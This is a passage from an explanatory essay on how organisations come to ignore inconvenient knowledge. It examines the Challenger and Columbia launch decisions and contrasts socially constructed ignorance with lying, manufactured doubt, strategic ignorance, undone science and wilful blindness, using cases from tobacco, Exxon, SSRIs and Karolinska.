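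The NASA side found a weakness in their evidence. The flight at 53°F had produced the worst soot, but one at 75°F had produced soot as well. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one. He testified that he may also have said that such a rule could ground the shuttle until April.

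Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until each saw he was getting nowhere. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then told the vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers decided to recommend launching, and Thiokol came back on the line and did so. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

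Shortly afterwards Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, to say that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters. He did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich, the launch director, the head of the Kennedy Space Center and NASA's associate administrator for space flight all testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objections. The next morning Challenger took off at 36°F (2°C) and broke apart 73 seconds later.

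### Did anybody know?

On Rayner's reading, the knowledge existed and the decision-makers could not "hear" it. Vaughan was already planning a paper on secrecy in organisations when Challenger exploded, according to Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*. Her first view was harsher than Rayner's. She recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the accident looked to her like the work of "amoral, calculating managers". She changed her mind after reading the documents in the National Archives. She concluded that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures and that the Commission had misunderstood its managers' technical language. Engineers could examine the rings only after a flight. Each time, they worked out what had gone wrong and tried to fix it, and the shuttle kept coming back.

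Vaughan attributes the failure of information to travel to what she calls structural secrecy. The way an organisation divides up work and condenses reports can hide the meaning of a problem from the people in charge, even if nobody is trying to hide it. For example, Aldrich told the Commission that his office received no anomaly reports about O-ring erosion because Marshall did not classify it as an anomaly. Similarly, Marshall's own review in February 1985 included an 18-page analysis of the damage, which raised the effect of cold. By the top-level review, the analysis had shrunk to a single chart that did not mention temperature.

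Whether Rayner or Vaughan is right depends on which piece of knowledge one has in mind.

On the night before the launch, nobody knew that Challenger's rings would fail. Thiokol's engineers had good reason to fear it but could not prove it. The Presidential Commission described tests that engineers ran after the accident. When they set the gap in the joint at Challenger's estimated average, 0.004 inches, the rings did not seal at 25°F and sealed consistently only at 55°F and above. With a wider starting gap, the rings usually sealed even at 25°F.

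The flight records contained better evidence. The managers looked only at flights with damaged rings, which were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it found that damage was more common at lower temperatures. Joints between segments had been damaged on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below.

The damage might have come from leak testing rather than cold. Early in 1984 engineers had raised the air pressure they used to check these joints for leaks, and the higher pressure could blow holes in the putty protecting the rings. All four cold flights came after that change. But among the fifteen flights made at the higher pressure, the Commission's data show damage on all four cold flights and only two of the eleven warm ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the six damaged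 flights would include all four cold ones is about 1 in 91, because only 15 of the 1,365 ways to pick four flights from fifteen consist entirely of damaged flights. This somewhat overstates the evidence, since the line between cold and warm was drawn afterwards. The last cold flight had also launched only fifteen days before the teleconference, and without it the chance rises to 1 in 36.

Even so, anyone with the records could have done this calculation in an afternoon, and the Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done such an analysis. Nobody had properly looked for the link between cold and damage, so it does not meet the availability condition. On this point, Vaughan's account fits the evidence better than Rayner's.

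People did know about the faulty design, and they had not kept that knowledge out of NASA. The fault was on the official list of critical items, and in August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a detailed briefing on the erosion. The Commission thought this briefing was enough to require a repair before the next flight. But the briefing paper concluded that it was safe to continue flying, and the flights went on.

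Normalisation of deviance helps to explain how officials could hear all this and carry on. At first any erosion contradicted the design, which assumed that hot gas would never reach the rings. Once managers had defined an acceptable amount of erosion, most new damage fell within that limit, so the information stayed in the files but no longer disturbed anyone. Rayner concentrates on how institutions keep awkward knowledge out, whereas here people let the knowledge in and changed the standard it violated. This still fits Douglas's idea of pollution, in which shoes on the table stop being dirt if the family decides they may go there.

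The third piece of knowledge is that Thiokol's engineers had opposed the launch. All 34 people on the call knew this without needing a theory of how rubber behaves. It was also relevant. The launch director testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had had the information, though he said this knowing how the flight had ended.

It is harder to show that the objection conflicted with an organising principle. Mulloy said he had not passed it on because it was a problem for his own level of management, which had resolved it, and because it broke no launch rule. Vaughan describes this kind of ordinary procedure. But his remark about April suggests a conflict, because a shuttle that could not fly in cold weather would not be the dependable, regularly scheduled vehicle that NASA had promised. The Commission also concluded that managers at Marshall tended to keep serious problems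 to themselves, and that Thiokol had reversed its advice to accommodate a major customer.

Ordinary rules do not explain the standard of proof either. Lund and Boisjoly both testified that a contractor normally had to show that it was safe to fly, but that this time Thiokol had to show that it was unsafe. Under the normal rule, inconclusive data would have been a reason to wait. The next morning, something similar happened to Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter and was worried about ice on the launch pad. Its vice president of engineering said that his team could not provide the proof of safety that NASA normally required. The ice turned out not to matter, but NASA had apparently reversed the burden of proof with two contractors within a day, on unrelated problems. Mason, however, said that the comments from Marshall had made little difference to his thinking.

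In a passage quoted on Goodreads, Vaughan writes that structural secrecy and a "culture of production" kept the engineers' working habits going. By "culture of production" she means an environment in which people took compromises between cost, schedule and safety for granted. Some readers have taken her to mean something close to Rayner's dismissal. For example, a US health agency's summary, AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), describes staff as minimising, explaining away or rejecting results they did not want.

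So Rayner's use of the case holds up fairly well for the engineers' objection but is too strong for the danger itself. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, told the NASA managers that night that if something went wrong, he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had agreed to fly the rocket outside its qualified conditions. *Power to Explore*, NASA's own history of Marshall, reports the Commission's conclusion that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. Both charges are serious, but only "had known" would mean that the managers had the knowledge and shut it out.

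### Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the left wing. The damage caused the shuttle to break apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven crew members. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to treat it as something to repair after landing. Vaughan, who worked with the board that investigated the accident, told Columbia Magazine that at a NASA lunch she attended after the board's report came out, one woman burst into tears and said, "I can't believe we did this again."

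The two accidents differ in what people could have found out. At the Challenger teleconference, no one could have tested the O-rings properly before morning. Columbia was in orbit for more than two weeks, and engineers worried about the wing asked for pictures of it. Their worry, like Thiokol's objection, was available and relevant, but nobody knew how badly the foam had damaged the wing because managers did not pursue the requests.

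## How it differs from lying, manufactured doubt, strategic ignorance and undone science

The Columbia managers who did not pursue the requests for pictures may have sincerely thought pictures would make no difference, or they may have preferred not to see the damage. Either way, they went without the information. Rayner's kind of ignorance is one of several that look alike from outside. They differ in who has the knowledge, who lacks it, and whether anyone intends this.

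The firm with the late booking system illustrates the differences. Its monthly report had no place for a finishing date, so the directors promised March in good faith. If they had known the date was impossible and promised it anyway, they would have lied. If they had paid a consultant to persuade the customer that nobody can predict when software will be ready, they would have manufactured doubt. A director who told the programmers never to put an estimate in writing, so that he could later say nobody had warned him, would be practising strategic ignorance. If he also strongly suspected the delay, a court might call him wilfully blind. If customers wanted to know whether the old system had overcharged them, but nobody would pay for the check, the missing check would be undone science.

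| | Does the knowledge exist, and who holds it? | Who goes without it? | Does anyone intend this? | Who gains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Socially constructed ignorance** | Yes: some members, or people nearby | The institution's own decision-makers | Not necessarily | Often nobody |
| **Lying** | Yes: the liar, as far as he can tell | The person he lies to | Yes | Usually the liar |
| **Manufactured doubt** | Yes: scientists, and often the company too | Customers, voters, legislators | Yes | The company |
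| **Strategic ignorance** | Sometimes: holders vary | Whoever would have to act or pay, or the public | Partly | Whoever can plead ignorance |
| **Undone science** | No | Those who need the answer, and everyone else | Often not | Sometimes those whom the answer would have cost money |
| **Wilful blindness** | Usually: somebody within easy reach | The person avoiding it | Yes | That person, until a court disagrees |

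A liar takes the truth into account, so lying falls outside Rayner's notion. The distinction is less clear in an organisation, where a press officer who has never heard the truth can deny it sincerely. The company can then mislead the public even though he has not lied. Executives can arrange this on purpose by keeping him out of meetings where the truth is discussed.

### Manufactured doubt

The historian Robert Proctor promoted the word "agnotology" for the study of how people produce ignorance. His main example, in the opening chapter of *Agnotology* (Proctor and Schiebinger, 2008), is the American tobacco industry. When evidence mounted in the early 1950s that cigarettes were killing tens of thousands of people a year, the manufacturers spent millions of dollars telling smokers that nobody had proved it. They dismissed epidemiology as mere statistics and autopsy findings as anecdotes.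 They said only laboratory experiments could settle the matter, though they knew that rats do not live long enough to develop cancer from breathing smoke. After researchers gave mice tumours by painting tobacco tar on their shaved backs, the companies admitted only that smoke contained "mouse carcinogens". Only an experiment on humans would have met their standard, and that would have been unethical.

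The companies also called for more research, which made delay look prudent. Later, in court, they made two claims that seem to contradict each other. They argued that everybody had always known smoking was dangerous, so smokers had only themselves to blame, but also that scientists had not proved it, so the companies had done nothing wrong by failing to warn anyone. The industry's expert witnesses reconciled the claims by treating what everybody knew as folk wisdom that science had been slow to confirm.

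Manufactured doubt leaves people outside the institution ignorant. The tobacco companies themselves took the danger of smoking into account when they planned their advertising and legal defence.

Agnotology also covers cases much closer to Rayner's. Proctor and Schiebinger include the case of European traders and colonists, who brought home the potato and quinine but not the peacock flower, a plant that women in the West Indies used to cause abortions. European governments wanted larger populations and gave contraception low priority. Proctor thinks perhaps nobody decided to leave this knowledge behind, and he admits that the boundary between deliberate and inadvertent neglect is not always clear.

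The oil company Exxon is a harder case than tobacco, partly because its scientists published much of what they knew. For *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes examined every projection of future temperatures they could find in the company's available records and its scientists' papers from 1977 to 2003. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five published papers. Twelve came from models the company's scientists had built or run themselves, usually with academic partners.

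The three researchers compared each projection with the warming that followed. They counted it as accurate if the 95 per cent margin of error for the difference between the two included zero. Ten of the 16 projections passed this test, or 63 per cent. Some of these were high, middle and low versions of a single forecast, and when the researchers counted each graph or table once, 10 out of 12 passed, or 83 per cent. Both figures became 75 per cent when they allowed for differences between the forecast and actual build-up of greenhouse gases. On average, the company's scientists projected 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C in projections by academic and government scientists.

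In 1982 Exxon staff circulated a confidential briefing to managers with a graph that projected the world would be 1.3°C warmer with 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air than with 450. In 2015 the chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said nobody really knew the effect of those same two levels, because "the models simply are not that good". An internal memo from 1988 had already recommended emphasising uncertainty in public.

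The accuracy test is somewhat generous, since a forecast with a wide margin of error passes more easily. Supran and Oreskes are also not neutral. They disclose that they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to persuade investors to sell their shares in such companies. But the documents are public, so anyone can check the figures against them, and the match with independent forecasts does not depend on the test's threshold.

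The projections do not show what Tillerson believed. If he and his colleagues planned their investments on the assumption that the forecasts were right, Exxon was doing what the tobacco companies did. If they had come to distrust their own scientists, the company was also keeping knowledge out of its own decisions, as Rayner describes. Either is possible, because Supran and colleagues compare the science with public statements, not with investment decisions.

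Companies that manufacture doubt usually need help from people who have no stake in it. *Manufacturing doubt* (2009) examines reporters' coverage of a trade association's attempts to discredit university research. It attributes the differences in how reporters used the association's claims largely to how they saw their role and their audience. A reporter who thought her job was to give both sides could spread confusion without meaning to.

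### Ignorance as a resource

Linsey McGoey's idea of strategic ignorance is broader than a plan to keep others ignorant. Her definition, which *How to study strategic ignorance in organizations* quotes, includes "deliberate insulation from unsettling information" and using what nobody knows to obtain resources, assert expertise or deny liability after a disaster. People can use ignorance in this second way without having caused it. For example, a director who honestly missed the delay may find his ignorance convenient once the customer sues.

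McGoey developed the idea by studying the British controversy over selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), antidepressants that include Prozac and Seroxat. Doctors and patients suspected that these drugs made some users suicidal or violent. In *The value of ignorance*, McGoey (2007) drew on interviews with policymakers, clinicians and expert advisers to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British drug regulator. She argues that regulators used ignorance strategically to escape liability for not disclosing adverse effects when they first learned of them. People in the National Health Service who had to write treatment guidelines could not get the trial data they needed.

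Her later study of Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure, makes the idea more precise. McGoey (2012), in *The logic of strategic ignorance*, reports that in disputes over drug regulation, doctors, regulators and manufacturers often compete to show who knew the least. People usually try to look well informed, so when they compete to look uninformed, at least one of them probably expects to be blamed.

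McGoey thinks the powerful are not the only ones who use ignorance in this way. In *Profitable failure* (McGoey, 2010) she describes a London debate about whether antidepressants work. The psychologist Irving Kirsch had pooled trials of four antidepressants and found that patients improved by 9.6 points on a standard depression scale with the drug and by 7.8 with a placebo. He called the 1.8-point difference too small to matter, because Britain's health guidelines body had set the threshold at three. Yet three years earlier he had co-written an article complaining that the body had not justified that threshold. His opponent Guy Goodwin defended the drugs, but agreed that the trials were often unrepresentative and that recruiters had financial reasons to exaggerate how ill their patients were. McGoey argues that each side knows the weaknesses of the trials it relies on and needs its audience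 not to dwell on them.

That goes a little too far for this example, since Kirsch told the audience that the threshold was arbitrary, and Goodwin volunteered the flaws in the trials. If both sides can admit such things to a packed lecture hall, the pressure to hide them can't be very strong there. McGoey's argument is more convincing about the regulator, which had more to lose.

### Undone science

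The sociologist Scott Frickel and his colleagues use "undone science" for research that nobody funds or finishes, though community groups or social movements often want it. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, federal and state agencies tested the city's soil and sediment for many chemicals. In a 2007 article, Frickel and Bess Vincent described an "unintended organization of ignorance" in this work. The agencies followed established regulatory routines, which largely predetermined what laboratories looked for and where crews took samples. These routines were suited to finding out what the flood had left behind, but were less useful to residents who wanted to know what decades of industry had left under their gardens.

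Nobody had information about her garden, so the agencies had no file to ignore. This is the main difference from Rayner's notion, which requires that somebody already know. But the two can overlap. If officials know that they have not tested the old factory sites, and then assure residents that the neighbourhood is safe, they have left out a gap they know about.

Antidepressant trials contained a similar gap. Ethics boards discourage researchers from enrolling severely ill patients, because they might receive a placebo instead of a treatment that works, so trials tend to exclude people who are suicidal. An epidemiologist told McGoey that he was therefore not surprised that early trials had missed the suicidal risk that practising doctors later noticed. He saw "nothing underhand about that". The manufacturers still benefited from the gap, and anyone who inferred their intention from that benefit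 would have wrongly suspected them of planning it.

### Wilful blindness

Criminal courts dealt with deliberate ignorance long before sociologists studied it. In 1976 an American appeals court upheld the conviction of a man named Jewell, who had driven a car into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He knew about the compartment and had not looked inside. The court treated this as equivalent to knowing, since otherwise any smuggler could protect himself by choosing not to look.

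The US Supreme Court set out the test for willful blindness in 2011, in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*. The person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate action to avoid learning of it. The case was a civil patent dispute, but the Court took the test from criminal law. A Hong Kong company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, without telling him about the copying. The Court distinguished willful blindness from recklessness, in which a person merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and from negligence, in which he should have known of the risk but did not.

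Most of Rayner's cases would fail this test. The directors who read the monthly report did not suspect a delay and did nothing to avoid hearing of one. The Columbia managers come closer, because they had received requests for pictures. But if they believed that falling foam meant only repairs after landing, as many of them apparently did, they did not think serious damage highly probable and so fail the first half of the test. This is awkward, because the habit of treating foam as routine put the crew in danger and would also be the managers' defence.

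The test also concerns what one person believes, whereas an organisation's relevant beliefs may be scattered among its staff. In a 1987 case about cash withdrawals that the Bank of New England had failed to report, an American court allowed the jury to combine what different employees knew and attribute it all to the bank. By that reasoning, the booking firm knew about the delay all along because its programmers did. Other courts have been reluctant to piece together a guilty intention in this way.

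### The dispute over intention

Rayner, McGoey and the organisation scholar Mats Alvesson could disagree about whether anyone at a silent meeting meant to be ignorant.

Rayner's "implicit" strategies require no conspiracy. His approach can explain ignorance that ruins the people who maintain it, which is harder to explain by their interests. The NASA managers who approved the Challenger launch, for example, gained nothing from the accident. According to the University of Oxford's *Steve Rayner navigating the post truth world*, Rayner and Daniel Sarewitz likewise blamed the troubles of the "post-truth" world less on malicious attacks on science than on experts who neglect public values, in what was Rayner's last essay.

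Still, "strategy" is an odd word for something nobody plans. It is harmless if it means only that people respond to awkward facts in a few regular ways, but misleading if it implies that their ignorance serves the institution, a claim that lacks support.

McGoey's best evidence is the kind of facts that people miss. Overwork and narrow categories should make officials miss convenient facts about as often as inconvenient ones. If they instead keep missing facts that could get them sued, self-interest explains this better than habit. The contest over who knew least about Ketek also makes little sense unless the parties understood how ignorance could help them. The weakness in her argument is that people may discover their ignorance is useful only after lawyers get involved, which wouldn't explain why they were ignorant in the first place.

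Alvesson, Einola and Schaefer (2022), in *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*, think that whether ignorance is deliberate is a matter of degree, not a yes-or-no question. They distinguish how much a person wants not to know from how hard the thing is to find out, and let both vary. In one of their examples, a new trader who is eager to please might sell risky housing securities before the 2008 financial crisis without understanding them, because the mathematics is difficult and he has little time. A senior partner could discover the hidden risks with modest effort, so his ignorance depends mainly on his not wanting to know. They exclude fraud and the tobacco industry from their account.

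Positions on the two scales can also change over time. Alvesson and colleagues give the example of Tristan Harris, a design ethicist at Google who sent some 15 to 20 colleagues a presentation about the company's responsibility for addictive products. By his own account, 400 people were viewing it at once later that day, staff from every department wrote to agree with him, and the co-founder Larry Page heard about it in three separate meetings, but then nothing happened. Alvesson and colleagues think the presentation made the problem easier to know about, while management's silence made people less willing to know. They call this analysis somewhat speculative, since they were not there, and it relies on what Harris said in a documentary. Their approach generally faces this difficulty, because a person's will not to know is hard to measure and people who would rather not know have good reason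 to exaggerate how hard it was to find out.

### A dose on file since 1990

A dispute over Seroxat fits both Rayner's category and McGoey's. In 2004 Richard Brook, who ran the mental health charity Mind, resigned from an expert group that was reviewing SSRIs for the British government. The Independent's *Drug safety agency is accused of cover-up* reported his complaint that regulators had suppressed evidence about unsafe doses and had held the crucial data since 1990. The group had raised its concerns with the government's Committee on the Safety of Medicines the previous October. In the week Brook resigned, the committee sent doctors "a reminder" that the recommended dose was 20 milligrams. In the previous year, about 17,000 people had been told to take more than that.

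If Brook was right about the data, Rayner could explain the silence without a cover-up. Officials would have read the figures to license the drug and set a recommended dose. They might then have seen prescribing as a matter for doctors, and so had no reason to reopen the file. McGoey could reply that by 2004 the regulators had more than a decade of inaction to explain, and that the word "reminder" was well chosen because it implied that any doctor who exceeded the recommended dose had already been told. For Alvesson and colleagues, the data were easy to find, so the only remaining question is how much anyone wanted to avoid finding them.

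Rayner's explanation is enough for the period before the October warning, and nothing in the newspaper's report contradicts it. After the warning, the committee could no longer say that the matter had escaped its attention, so the wait of several months needs another explanation. That explanation may be innocent, since committees are slow and somebody had to check the figures. Minutes and letters from those months would help to decide, especially if they showed whether anyone had discussed liability. The same ignorance may have begun as Rayner describes and continued as McGoey describes, so it would be a mistake to ask which of them is right about the whole period.

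### What turns on the choice

Who is to blame, and for what, depends on which account fits the case. If Rayner is right, perhaps no individual is guilty of more than carelessness, though the organisation may still owe compensation for what it ought to have known. If McGoey is right, particular people avoided knowing or exploited the ignorance, and they should answer for it. Alvesson and colleagues would blame the senior partner more than the new trader.

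But proof of intention may not be enough for a conviction. GlaxoSmithKline, the maker of Seroxat, had trial data showing that the drug did not work for depressed children and increased their risk of suicidal behaviour. McGoey and Jackson (2009), in *Seroxat and the suppression of clinical trial data*, say the company deliberately withheld the data. After a four-and-a-half-year investigation, the MHRA announced in March 2008 that GlaxoSmithKline would not face prosecution, because the law at the time had not been clear enough about what companies had to disclose.

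The choice matters even more for the remedy, because a fix for one kind of ignorance can make another worse. The booking firm could solve its problem by adding a line for the finishing date to the monthly report. If a director had been avoiding that date on purpose, he would make sure the line stayed blank or vague, and the firm would need a rule that made him responsible for the answer. But if the firm introduced harsh personal penalties when the only problem was the design of the form, its managers would learn that a written warning could end their careers, and they would start asking the programmers to tell them things in person instead of in writing.

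## Denial and dismissal

If a programmer warns a director in the corridor that the March deadline can't be met, he can change the subject and carry on as before, and nobody will be able to prove that she told him. Rayner calls this kind of response denial. If she emails the whole board, somebody has to reply, perhaps by saying that programmers are always pessimistic. Rayner calls that kind of reply dismissal.

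Denial need not be deliberate, because Rayner's definition, as Flyvbjerg reports it, includes organisations that are unable to acknowledge information as well as those that refuse to. But someone inside or outside the organisation must be trying to bring the information to everyone's attention. If a programmer knows about a delay but hasn't spoken up, the board is ignorant of the delay but isn't denying it.

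In *Public Sector Organizational Failure* (2020), Hendy and Tucker study a British hospital where standards fell and an unacceptable number of patients died. Drawing on testimony to a public inquiry, they argue that loyalty, professional identity and faith in the hospital's leaders created a "narrative of silence", which staff used to justify ever more serious failings. Staff seem to have been more unable than unwilling to recognize these failings, because they gradually lost touch with what was happening around them.

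Dismissal allows for a little engagement with the information, but people then have to give a reason for rejecting it, which others can examine.

### Why the order matters

Rayner lists denial, dismissal, diversion and displacement in increasing order of sophistication, and Gatzweiler and colleagues write of denial's "rudimentary simplicity". The order makes sense because with each strategy an institution concedes more to the person giving the warning, and has to work harder to keep the concession harmless. People who deny a warning concede nothing. People who dismiss it concede that it exists, so they need an argument against it. Those who use diversion concede that the subject deserves some activity, and those who use displacement concede that there is a problem to manage.

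The booking firm could go through all four strategies. The board can deny the problem by staying silent while the programmer is speaking to one director at a time, but not once she has written to all of them. It can then dismiss her warning by calling her pessimistic, until the supplier's own engineers send a schedule that shows the same delay. Directors who still want to keep the March date might then set up a working group on staff morale, which would be diversion. If that doesn't satisfy anyone, they could start tracking a monthly "confidence score" for March, which would be displacement.

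A warning becomes harder to deny as it reaches more people and leaves a written record, and harder to dismiss as it becomes more precise and comes from people with more authority. But organisations need not respond in a fixed order. They can ignore one critic while arguing with another, or fall silent again when the newspapers lose interest.

### Climate scientists and climate campaigners

The climate examples in Rayner's Boulder talk were self-censorship at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and campaigners' refusal to consider alternatives to Kyoto. Both are hard to place among his four strategies, and the abstract that Pielke posted does not assign them to any.

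The IPCC's approval process gives its authors a motive to censor themselves. According to INGSA (2023), an international network for science advice to governments, thousands of volunteer scientists write the IPCC's reports roughly every six years. Government representatives approve the outlines and the final content. An author who expects them to object to a finding may leave it out.

Self-censorship of this kind is better understood as something people do when they expect others to deny or dismiss what they say. It does not quite fit the definition of denial itself, because the author has stopped trying to bring the finding to anyone's attention.

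Rayner had served on the IPCC, so he may have seen this happen, but his abstract gives no details. Other scientists have described similar pressures. One told MAHB, a Stanford-based environmental network, that among those who speak to policymakers there are "some taboo topics that you cannot talk about", and gave the target of limiting warming to two degrees as an example. In Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"*, the IPCC lead author Kevin Trenberth says that climate denial campaigns "can absolutely influence what you do and what you write about". These remarks make self-censorship plausible, but neither is about a specific finding that was left out of a report. Some researchers have found that the panel underestimated certain effects of warming, which could be due to self-censorship or just to scientists' usual caution.

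The Kyoto example differs because the campaigners refused to consider a proposal, not a fact, and Rayner was one of the people making it.

Kyoto's defenders could answer that its first emission targets covered the years 2008 to 2012, so it was early to call the treaty a failure in 2007, when Rayner proposed replacing it. It was the only agreement that set binding limits on rich countries' emissions, and negotiators had spent years building it. The Bush administration, which had rejected Kyoto in 2001, was promoting voluntary technology partnerships, and campaigners could reasonably suspect that governments would use talk of alternatives as an excuse for delay.

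A campaigner who gave these reasons was dismissing the alternatives, perhaps correctly, while one who refused to discuss whether Kyoto was reducing emissions at all was closer to denial. Knowing how common each response was would require a record of what particular campaigners said.

### A study the planners did not want to publicise

The American Planning Association changed its response to Flyvbjerg's study of transport projects after silence failed. The study found average cost overruns of 34 per cent for bridges and tunnels and 20 per cent for roads, in addition to the overruns on rail. Nine out of ten projects cost more than estimated, and estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years.

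After senior people at the association cancelled the press campaign, a staff member at its journal offered to approach the American media himself. Within days he withdrew the offer, explaining that the association had "particular political reasons" for not drawing attention to the findings. The association also told the journal to pass on all reporters' enquiries, so that association staff could talk to the reporters before sending them the study. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors then offered the story directly to *The New York Times* and *The Sunday Times* of London, and both ran it in July 2002.

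The association then posted a comment on its website, written by the press officer who had planned the original publicity. The comment praised the study's technical skill but warned readers against "being overly analytical" about processes that it said were really democratic and political.

Flyvbjerg classifies the association's silence as denial and its comment as diversion. The comment looks more like dismissal, since it acknowledged the study and gave readers a reason to take it less seriously. When he asked to publish a reply, the association did not answer, even after a reminder, so it had apparently gone back to denial.

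Even the original silence is an imperfect example of denial. The people who cancelled the campaign understood the findings well enough to worry about them. They were trying to limit what the public heard, which is closer to concealment than to ignorance. The association may still have been ignorant in other decisions, such as how strictly to police its members. A former president of the association told Flyvbjerg that he could not recall it expelling a single planner for ethical violations in about 40 years, though its chief executive said that some had lost their membership.

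Flyvbjerg, the aggrieved author, wrote the only detailed account of the affair. He kept his sources anonymous to protect them, so readers cannot check the quotations, but he showed drafts to the main sources. An editor at the journal agreed that the association had "seriously breached its own ethics". In the association's favour, its journal had published the study and later printed the authors' response to a critical letter.

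The association could also have objected that the researchers had measured the overruns but only inferred that planners had lied. A professional body might reasonably hesitate to advertise that inference. But in the passages of its comment that Flyvbjerg quotes, the association neither makes this objection nor disputes any of the figures. In 2005 it did publicise a later paper by the same three researchers, on inaccurate traffic forecasts. Flyvbjerg thinks the association found their constructive work easier to accept than their criticism.

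### Five years of warnings at Karolinska

In November 2010 Karolinska, a leading Swedish medical university and the hospital next to it, recruited the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini. Its press releases presented his operations to replace patients' windpipes with plastic tubes as a breakthrough. But the tubes did not integrate with the surrounding tissue, and his patients suffered repeated severe complications. Managers received warnings about him from 2010 to 2015. Karolinska fired him only in 2016, after *Vanity Fair* and Swedish television had covered the story.

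Essén and Alvesson studied how managers could keep ignoring warnings for so long when the warnings kept changing. They collected 5,793 pages of documents, conducted 23 interviews with 17 people, and obtained 44 audio recordings of witness hearings from the court case that followed. The warnings had reached managers at five levels.

"Ignoring work" is the effort of justifying inaction. At Karolinska, managers did this by treating some questions as too uncertain for anyone to answer and others as already settled, and each judgement made the other easier to defend.

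The early warnings were informal. When Karolinska was recruiting Macchiarini, four of the five former colleagues who gave references described a technically outstanding surgeon with a "questionable moral compass" or a taste for excessive risk. The department head wrote to the head of the university that he recognised the type from the pioneers of Swedish transplant surgery. The recruiters then asked a Tuscan politician known to admire Macchiarini for another opinion, which was very positive.

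From 2011, four employees told their managers about the complications they were seeing after Macchiarini's operations. After long silences, they got a meeting where, one of them recalled, the head asked why they were being so regressive. In 2013 two of them took their concerns to a pair of senior professors, one of whom was secretary of the Nobel Assembly, which awards the prize in medicine. The professors said the matter was too advanced for them to understand. So managers were sure that Macchiarini was a genius and that his critics lacked imagination, but thought it impossible to know whether his operations were working.

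From 2014 denial became harder to maintain. The internal critics submitted a 400-page report on signs of research malpractice. A researcher from abroad formally accused Macchiarini of exaggerating the success of his operations in several papers in *The Lancet*. A new head of the university referred this accusation to the ethics committee, which found it unsubstantiated and said the issues belonged to the philosophy of science, not research ethics.

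After *The New York Times* reported the accusations, he commissioned an external review. It ran to about 1,500 pages and found Macchiarini guilty of research malpractice. Shortly afterwards he announced that the university had cleared Macchiarini and would not investigate further.

In these later years managers no longer relied on Macchiarini's genius. They took it as settled that a thorough investigation was not their responsibility, and they treated the consequences of starting one as uncertain. Employees remembered hearing that no one could foresee the damage to donations, careers and Karolinska's reputation.

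Silence, attacks on the critics and formal reasons for inaction followed one another roughly in Rayner's order. The managers collected a surprising amount of information. Rayner allows for some minimal engagement in dismissal, but a review of 1,500 pages is more than that. One employee described an effort "to know just enough to be able to dismiss the warnings".

Essén and Alvesson considered simpler explanations, including that the managers were too busy or did not understand, and report that several of their sources contradicted these. They acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. Most of the managers were speaking years later, some of them in court, where they had good reason to sound innocent. Comparing this testimony with emails and press statements from the time helps, but it cannot establish what a manager privately believed in 2013. The researchers also chose the case because it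 was extreme, so it is weak evidence of how often organisations behave like this. One manager told them, "To be honest, I had no idea what to do." They conclude that the ignoring was partly a way of coping and partly an attempt to protect the breakthrough and Karolinska's reputation.

### The same study with the names swapped

It is hard to tell from a case like Karolinska whether people rejected evidence because it was weak or because they disliked it. In *Morally offensive scientific findings activate cognitive chicanery*, Clark, Kerry and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these reasons in five experiments with 7,040 American adults recruited online.

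Participants read short descriptions of research. One pair, identical except for the result, described a survey that had found either that liberals were more open-minded about scientific evidence than conservatives, or the reverse. Participants rated how clear the writing was, whether data could answer such a question, and how offensive they found the results. If conservatives find the writing less clear only when the result is unfavorable to conservatives, the quality of the writing can't be the reason.

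The first two experiments, with about a thousand participants in total, gave mixed results. In the second, swapping the names had almost no effect on how confusing people found the text, but it made them slightly more likely to say that research could not answer the question.

The later experiments used a study of political intolerance and produced clearer effects. In the largest, 3,222 participants rated comments that earlier readers had supposedly left. When the study portrayed their own side as the more intolerant, support for comments calling the text incomprehensible rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale among liberals and one and a half points among conservatives. Both groups also rated comments that put personal experience above data more favourably, and reported slightly less trust in science in general.

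The last experiment added complaints that contradict each other, for example that the researchers were unintelligent and that they were using their high intelligence to manipulate people. Participants agreed more with both complaints when the study of intolerance reflected badly on their own side. Clark and colleagues call this "overkill". Each participant saw only one complaint from each contradictory pair about any given study, so the experiment shows that a group of offended people can produce contradictory objections, but not that the same person would make both. The same might happen on a committee whose members each object for a different reason.

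The effects depended on the topic. When the research was about whether men make better mentors, several effects, including the one on confusion, fell below the conventional threshold for a "small" effect. The researchers also tried to strengthen people's wish to suppress the findings by telling them that the comments they endorsed would appear publicly with the research, but this did not work.

Prior beliefs may explain part of what Clark and colleagues found. Someone with good grounds for thinking a result false can reasonably suspect that the sample was too small, as they accept. But prior beliefs do not explain complaints about clarity well, because swapping two words does not make a text harder to read. A bigger limitation for Rayner's purposes is that the participants read alone and had no organisation to protect. The experiments show a tendency that people may bring to a board meeting,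 but they do not show what the board will do.

### When is it right to reject a warning?

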